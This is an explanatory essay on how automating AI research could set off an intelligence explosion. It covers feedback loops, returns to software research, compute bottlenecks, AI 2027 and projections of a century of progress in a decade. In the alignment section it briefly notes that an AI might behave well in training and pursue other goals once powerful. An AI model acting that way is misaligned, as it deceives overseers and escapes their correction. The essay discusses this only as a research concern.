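# What an AI-driven intelligence explosion could look like: faster science, self-expanding industry and the politics that would remain

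## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), which would begin once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Better AI would speed up AI research, which would in turn produce better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is uncertain whether such an acceleration will happen. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, who agreed that AI could come to improve itself in repeated rounds but disagreed on when this might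 happen and how to govern it.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design them better than people can, and could design one better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He had sketched the idea earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), in which people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work.

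Good's argument depends on a step he left implicit. As the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, each new system has to build a better one in turn. One improved successor doesn't guarantee many more. The easiest improvements come first, and if the gains shrink quickly enough from one round to the next, the sequence levels off.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies away if it is below one. Fermi's pile ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the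 breakdown of short-lived fission products. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But how much each round returns and how long it takes also matter for AI. For software, researchers measure the return as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The length of a round depends on what somebody has to train, manufacture or build before the next one can start.

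Good's machine had to surpass everyone at everything. The requirement is lower in current discussion, because a loop could start with systems that are good at AI research and mediocre at other things. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two interpretations of such facts. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others think programmers have gained a better tool, much as accountants did when they moved from paper to spreadsheets.

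### What goes into AI progress

Developers train an AI model by running a program that uses a vast number of examples to adjust the model's internal numbers and improve its outputs. Chips supply the computing power, or compute, to train the model and to run it afterward. Better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of compute. The model learns from data: text from the internet, demonstrations by human experts and, increasingly, its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check.

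MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Over roughly the same period, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance roughly threefold each year. These gains multiply, so "effective compute", the amount that would be needed to get the same result with the old methods, grows more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer before answering, may add another factor of three, though that figure comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic.

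Data are harder to put on the same scale. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. Where a computer can check answers quickly, as in mathematics and coding, developers can get around the shortage by letting models practise. Much of AI research can also be checked quickly, because an AI system can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the result improved. A similar check in biology may require a living cell and take several weeks.

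All of these inputs depend on research labour. People invent the algorithms, design the chips and work out how to generate useful data. If AI systems can take over that work, they could improve AI through each input.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three such places in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

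In the software feedback loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods, and the resulting models do the next round of research on the same chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though smaller adjustments to an existing model can take days.

In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. An advance improves AI only after factories have used it to make a large stock of chips, which takes many months. The wait depends on the kind of advance. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design at once, but for an improved printing machine, ASML must first build it and the factory must install it.

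The chip production loop is the most physical. AI systems and robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Researchers at Forethought expect the loops to start in that order. AI companies work entirely on computers and keep detailed records of their workflows, so their research is the easiest to automate. The short delay also gives them a strong reason to begin there. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on knowledge passed from master to apprentice inside other firms. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI.

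The paper describes three ways the loops could combine. In the rapid scenario, software alone multiplies effective compute a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips. In the bumpy scenario, software progress surges but slows after a roughly thousandfold gain, and the next acceleration has to wait for hardware. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to sustain acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up only as the whole chain of chip production expands, though it could eventually become extremely fast.

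### Doubling times and the length of a round

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2% a year, a common rate for a rich economy, output doubles in about 35 years and grows by about 22% in ten years. If output doubles every year instead, it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, in ten years.

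Ord distinguishes doubling time from what he calls generation time, the time one round of a feedback loop takes. If a round takes time *T* and multiplies capability by *m*, the doubling time is *T* / log₂ *m*. A three-month round that doubles capability therefore has the same doubling time as a six-month round that quadruples it. But halfway through the six-month round, the improved system doesn't exist yet, so nobody can use it to work on the next one.

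The difference matters most for the popular idea that growth could reach infinity at a definite date. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, who imagined AI researchers running on computers whose speed they keep doubling. Each doubling halves the time they need for the next. If the first takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord proves that growth in such step-by-step models can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a fixed minimum above zero, growth may still be faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

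He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. The models are useful if they fit some stretch of the curve before physical limits slow growth, and that stretch could cover an enormous range of capability.

### From AI research to science and industry

Systems that can do AI research could probably do other research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "AI research effort" for the combined research work of all running AI systems, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it. The supply of skilled researchers has always limited technical progress, and they argue that adding a very large amount of AI research effort could cause a technology explosion, meaning a large, sustained rise in the rate of progress across many fields. The effect would be uneven because mathematics and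 computational biology can advance a long way through reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development have to wait for expensive or slow experiments.

Industry comes next in the chain. Factories today need people to build, supply and supervise them, so adding machines without adding workers eventually stops being worthwhile. Faster research would help design better robots, which could remove that limit. Robots and automated factories would then build more robots and factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting rapid growth of physical production an industrial explosion. They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. The expansion would then feed back into AI progress by producing more power stations and chips, which would provide the compute to train better AI and run more of it.

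Economic growth can also speed up research by paying for more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop alongside another, in which advances in each research sector speed up the others. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the two loops exceeds the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

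Each link in the chain is a separate claim. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI superior to people in every area might not speed up technology much, because experiments, regulation and obtaining specialised materials take time. Growth could also conceivably speed up without AI that is smarter than people. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds, none smarter than a human, and the world economy doubles within months.

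### Aligned AI and the politics it leaves

Good predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. AI researchers now call this problem alignment. An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals its developers or legitimate users intend. A very capable system isn't necessarily aligned, since it might behave well during training and pursue something else later, when it has the power to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that alignment has no widely accepted solution.

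MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there would still be much to worry about if developers solved alignment. They reject the common view that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve their other problems. An aligned AI system does what somebody intends, but alignment doesn't determine whose intentions it follows or whether they are good. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. An automated army aligned with the dictator would do neither.

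The definition includes the word "legitimate", but a government and a company may both claim the right to direct the same system, and no engineering test can decide between them. People would also have to settle who receives the income when machines do most of the work, who may claim resources in space, and what they owe to AI systems that might have experiences of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such matters "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes.

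Forecasts fall into three broad camps. Some researchers expect a software explosion on existing chips, perhaps within months. Others put more weight on a broad acceleration of science and industry over a decade or so, with or without a software explosion at the start. A third group expects AI to spread gradually through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

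## The case for a rapid explosion in software

The argument for a software explosion starts from the number of automated researchers a company could run on chips it already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in an influential 2024 essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expected the chips of 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading AI company then employed. He argued that these systems would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The reasoning was loose but hard to dismiss, because a millionfold increase in research effort would have to speed up progress only tenfold. He expected early automated researchers in 2026 or 2027, the tenfold acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

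A newer headcount, by Chan and colleagues, is close to his. They estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. On AI research tasks, models use roughly 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computing power to run than current systems do.

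A workforce that large would surely speed up progress at first. Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly the easy discoveries ran out.

### When each doubling comes sooner

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed that question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their argument depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research effort to date makes software four times as efficient.

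Let *S* be the level of software and *R* the cumulative research effort, so that *S* = *R*^*r* in suitable units. Doubling *S* requires multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would also take 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the last, and progress would slow down.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies, so the workforce grows in proportion to *S*. Each doubling has twice the workforce of the last one, which halves the time it needs:

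time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is exactly one, doublings come at regular intervals. If it is higher, they come faster and faster.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the second takes 5.3 months, the third 4.8 and the seventh 3. Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times, take a little over three years, compared with five years if every doubling took six months. If *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the second takes 8.1 months, the third takes 10.9, and all ten take almost 27 years.

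So at an *r* of 1.2, compressing years into months depends mostly on the jump in pace when AI systems first take over the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that jump for a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but the pace rises far less because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share the same chips. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace 2.8 times and having them think 30 times as fast raises it another 5.5 times, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys and interviews with AI researchers ran from 10 to 28. Forethought chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems might already have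 made the easiest discoveries. If the pace jumps eightfold at the start, the ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 take under five months.

Duplicated effort and shared chips also weaken the acceleration that follows. Forethought multiplies the exponent in the formula by about 0.3 to allow for them. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last, so software has to double 20 times before the pace doubles. The ten doublings take about six and a half months. On these values, nearly all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump, and *r* matters mostly for how long the high speed lasts.

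Chan and colleagues leave out the initial jump and still get a fast acceleration. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at the present rate would then take five weeks. However, their parameters imply that doubling the research workforce multiplies the pace by 2.6, as if researchers became more productive as their numbers grew. Forethought assumes a factor of about 1.5, even before allowing for limited chips. With that factor and the same *r*, the tenfold rise would take about three years.

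### Estimating the returns

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. Forethought thinks the best data come from the research group Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times. Forethought then adjusts this figure for the conditions of a software explosion.

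| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements become scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

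Forethought treats anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

The final estimate in the table depends heavily on judgement. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 rests on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the final estimate would be about 0.6, well below the threshold. Forethought's separate estimate, which counts only gains in running efficiency, is between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the three downward adjustments at the end of the table.

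*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates. Chan and colleagues report that its central values for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above one.

The historical record may also be misleading. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting published authors, so their estimate depends on which neighbouring fields they include. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some apparent software gains may have depended on it. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If so, *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than past data suggest. But *r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after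 the main training, and because one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models badly specified, and they recommend experiments.

The argument so far applies once AI does all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that also covers the period when people still do part of it. Progress speeds up without extra people or chips if each one-point gain on an index of AI capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate of that increase is 9% since coding agents arrived, though the figure appears to be rising.

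### Experiments need chips

The most serious objection is that AI research requires experiments, so past a certain point additional researchers would only be waiting for the same chips. Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling version he had heard: if extra research effort speeds progress so much, why don't the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute more to progress at the leading companies?

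Economists have a standard formula for such cases. If the pace of progress *Y* depends equally on labour *L* and computing power *K*, then

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Hold *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to nothing, and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting level. In American manufacturing, where *K* stands for machinery, one estimate puts ρ at about −0.4, which means a ceiling of less than six times the starting pace. Writers at Epoch AI argued that, with a value like that, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

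Davidson answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and the corresponding ceilings from about 2 to 100. But these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster too. Eight AI researchers surveyed guessed that progress would go about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one instead of the median.

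Davidson's other main reply is that research needs chips only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Unlimited researchers could also remove bugs before a run begins, stop failing runs early and learn more from small ones. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited chips make little difference early on but could slow progress severely once AI labour is about 100,000 times the human contribution.

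*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other from the behaviour of AI companies. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if the two can replace each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing power. The paper uses figures on wages, staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. From these it estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above one, labour can make up for missing chips and there is no ceiling on progress.

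The baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, which favours an explosion. A second model assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These experiments become more expensive as the largest models grow, and better algorithms don't make more of them possible, because the leading models use up the same gains. This model gave a σ of about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

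The data are too limited to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. When they priced computing power differently, their baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold for an explosion, though they describe their results as robust.

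Davidson had already questioned whether near-frontier experiments matter that much. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence that an explosion could happen with a fixed supply of chips, because total computing power was growing throughout those years. Davidson himself puts the chance at only 10–40% that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

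### Training runs take months

Training a new leading model takes about three months, which could also slow an explosion, however quickly AI systems invent better methods.

Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given capability also lets a company train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips. Forethought estimates that in a typical accelerating case, software would double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, or six times if developers used an extra doubling to shorten training. The extra doubling barely changes the probabilities in Forethought's main simulation.

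A separate Forethought note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), finds a larger delay. If training runs last 100 days at the start, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are extreme. If they start at 30 days, it takes about twice as long and usually more than seven months. The delay is larger because the runs are still long when the explosion begins, whereas in the note's theoretical analysis they shrink beforehand.

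Developers can also keep adjusting an existing model, though Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much this can improve it. Training time therefore makes an explosion within days or weeks implausible, but one that takes about a year is still possible.

### Where progress would level off

Software can't improve forever, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. Forethought estimates how much improvement remains by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumes that training the first fully automated AI researchers takes about 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would then make training about 10,000 times more efficient, with a range of 100 to a million times.

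AI systems could also become more efficient learners than humans. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. That is far too little data for its size by the rules of thumb developers use for AI models, and a model with a better balance of size and data might match the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. AI systems could also study only relevant material and use learning methods free of the brain's biological constraints. Forethought estimates the total room for improvement at 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, but acknowledges that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

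Even the low end, a millionfold gain, is far beyond anything on record. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A millionfold gain is more than 1,000 times larger than that.

The explosion would start to slow well before software reached the limit. Forethought assumes that *r* declines steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below one a sixth of the way there, and each doubling after that takes longer than the last.

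Forethought ran many simulations across its ranges for the initial jump, *r*, the duplication of effort and the limit. In these simulations, the probability that software alone would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year is about 60%. The probability of compressing those three years into four months is about 40%, and that of compressing ten years into one is about 20%. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Effective compute grew about a millionfold over those two steps combined. By one estimate that Forethought cites, another increase of that size could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

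The simulations hold computing power constant, which probably makes their results too conservative, because companies would keep buying chips. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess the legal risks.

### AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI systems reach superintelligence by 2027 by improving themselves. The forecast relies less on *r* than Forethought's does. *AI 2027* first estimates how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed them up along the way.

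The acceleration begins with a "superhuman coder", an AI system that matches the best human programmers but has poorer judgement about which experiments are worth running. According to Forethought's summary of the analysis behind the scenario, this system makes software progress about five times as fast, so a year's worth takes around ten weeks. The speedup is no larger, despite the fast and expert coding, because people still supply much of the judgement at this point and chips are still scarce.

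A "superhuman AI researcher" comes next. It matches the best human researcher, including in the judgement that the coder lacked, and the company can run many copies of it at high speed. The same analysis gives a speed-up of 417 times, at which a year's worth of progress takes about 21 hours. At that rate, superintelligence would follow soon, even if human researchers would have needed decades to reach it.

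The analysis accounts for limited chips. It estimates the gains from smaller experiments, better priorities, better designs and less wasted computing power. AI researchers were also asked how they would manage with a tenth of the computing power, and they thought their progress would be only 40% slower.

Still, a 417-fold speed-up is very large. In the economists' formula, achieving it on fixed chips requires a ρ above about −0.12, which is closer to zero than any of the economic estimates Davidson cites. The speed-up is also 13 times the highest initial speed-up in Forethought's range, though Forethought assumed a less capable system. A rough calculation with Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the median *AI 2027* forecast.

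## The case for a century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They give a self-sustaining software feedback loop, or software explosion, roughly even odds, but their argument doesn't depend on one. It does require AI research effort to catch up with human research effort and then keep growing, though it can grow far more slowly than it did when they wrote in March 2025.

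### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the discoveries and inventions of 1925–2025 all arriving in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, pilots make the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. Penicillin, the contraceptive pill, satellites and the internet also arrive by 1935.

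Political events speed up too. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, the same history would happen sooner. But human thought is hard to speed up, and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. In 2020, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A century of progress in a decade would therefore be more like a century of change at the normal speed with everyone awake for only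 an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people would have much less time to understand major decisions before making them, though they don't argue that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress.

### How research effort would grow

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that in early 2025 AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold and models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

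Together, these trends would allow the number of running AI systems of the same ability to grow 25-fold each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that most of them might do work other than research, but if the share doing research stays constant, AI research effort grows at the same rate.

Even rapid growth in AI research effort adds little to total research effort while AI's contribution is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse define "parity" as the point at which AI adds as much research effort as doubling the number of human researchers would. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, it is less than 0.2% of human effort two years before parity and 25 times human effort one year after. From then on, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI research effort.

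They think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. They describe a conservative scenario and an aggressive one for the ten years after parity.

| Growth per year after parity (ten-year total in brackets) | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2× (1,000×) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× (10,000×) | 5× (10⁷×) |
| Computing power for running models | 2× (1,000×) | 2.5× (10,000×) |
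| AI research effort | 5× (about 10⁷×) | 25× (about 10¹⁴×) |
| Human research effort | 1.04× | 1.04× |

The conservative case assumes that a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing and that there is no software feedback loop. The aggressive case assumes a feedback loop and plenty of room for larger training runs. At one point the paper's text gives the conservative total as ten billion, but fivefold growth each year for ten years comes to about ten million, which is the figure in the table.

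### From effort to progress

Ten million times as much research effort would not produce ten million times as much progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from the economics of growth, in which *A* is the level of technology and *S* is total research effort:

yearly growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for overlap between researchers working in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. By one estimate, the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. With λ at 0.75, data like these give a β of about 2.4.

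Technology in the model means productivity, or how much an economy can produce from a given amount of labour and capital. If research effort grows at a steady rate, productivity growth settles at λ/β times that rate. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and effort growing at 4% a year, productivity grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century of progress at that rate multiplies productivity by about 3.5.

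To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Because of the overlap, an immediate tenfold acceleration takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much research effort. The difficulty of finding new ideas then rises ten times as fast, so effort must also grow by 40% a year, ten times its current rate. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by about 29. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620 times.

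This calculation assumes that effort jumps at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if effort rose smoothly instead, it would have to grow by about 100% a year, or 1,000-fold over the decade. That estimate is slightly too low. Solving their equation directly gives about 80 years of progress if effort doubles every year. A full century requires growth of about 120% a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade.

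The conservative case far exceeds all of these figures. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce more than 300 years of progress at recent rates. Because research also needs experiments and equipment, they raise their requirement by another factor of ten, to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the conservative total.

Extra research effort adds relatively little progress at this scale. With steady growth, each doubling of the level of technology takes about nine times as much research effort as the last. The aggressive case ends with ten million times more effort than the conservative one, but the same equation gives it only about twice as much progress, roughly 650 years' worth. The conclusion that a decade could bring a century of progress is therefore fairly robust, because effort can fall short of the forecast by a factor of thousands and still be enough.

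This robustness has limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That is true, since a hundredth of the 2025 growth rate is about 24% a year, six times the human rate. But a decade of growth at 24% would increase effort less than ninefold, enough for only about 19 years of progress.

### The inputs in 2026

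The growth rates behind the argument date from early 2025, and Epoch AI's 2026 figures on computing power are close to them. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when, as Epoch AI notes, ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge in demand.

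The total stock of chips limits how many AI systems can run at once. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Capacity for agents grew faster because it also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, and Nvidia's newest chips are much better on both.

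The larger figure comes from a model of what the chips could do. When Epoch AI checked that model against a real AI system, one of these chips reached only about half its predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Nvidia's recent change of chip design raised capacity per chip about eightfold, but the next should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

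The best evidence on efficiency is the price of a given level of performance. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured this price on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying this by the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would count better chips twice, because they both raise capacity and lower prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year. Dividing Roodman's 13-fold by 1.35 leaves a little under tenfold. Multiplying that by the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power gives 25-fold a year, the same as the 2025 estimate.

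However, falling prices may overstate the gains in efficiency. Prices fall by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new but by only 32% a quarter after two years, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. This is probably because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors match it. At the slower rate, AI research effort would grow about ninefold a year, which is still faster than in the conservative case.

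### Counting AI systems as researchers

These figures all describe the amount of AI that companies can run. To convert them into research effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, before the model adjusts for overlap. They call this assumption reasonable but acknowledge room for disagreement.

Working hours are clearly the wrong measure of how much research AI can do, because the best models can't yet replace a researcher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run enough copies of the best current models to match the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The world has about ten million researchers, so a tenth of these chips would be enough to overtake them if an AI hour equalled a researcher's hour. But in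 a November 2026 test reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models tried tasks from the organisation's own staff, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Counting the labour that AI saves can be just as misleading. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a year of its output would have taken 300 billion hours of laboratory work. That is about 15 years of work for every researcher in the world, but biology advanced far less than that, because nobody would have spent so much labour on protein structures. AlphaFold supports their point that AI can be far better than people at particular research tasks, but it doesn't show how much a general AI researcher would add.

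Large numbers can't always make up for lower ability. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who played together against him, voting on each move with advice from four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a reason to think their growth rate is too low, since developers can use efficiency gains to make each AI smarter. The game also suggests that a huge number of AI systems might contribute little if each had slightly worse judgement than the best scientists.

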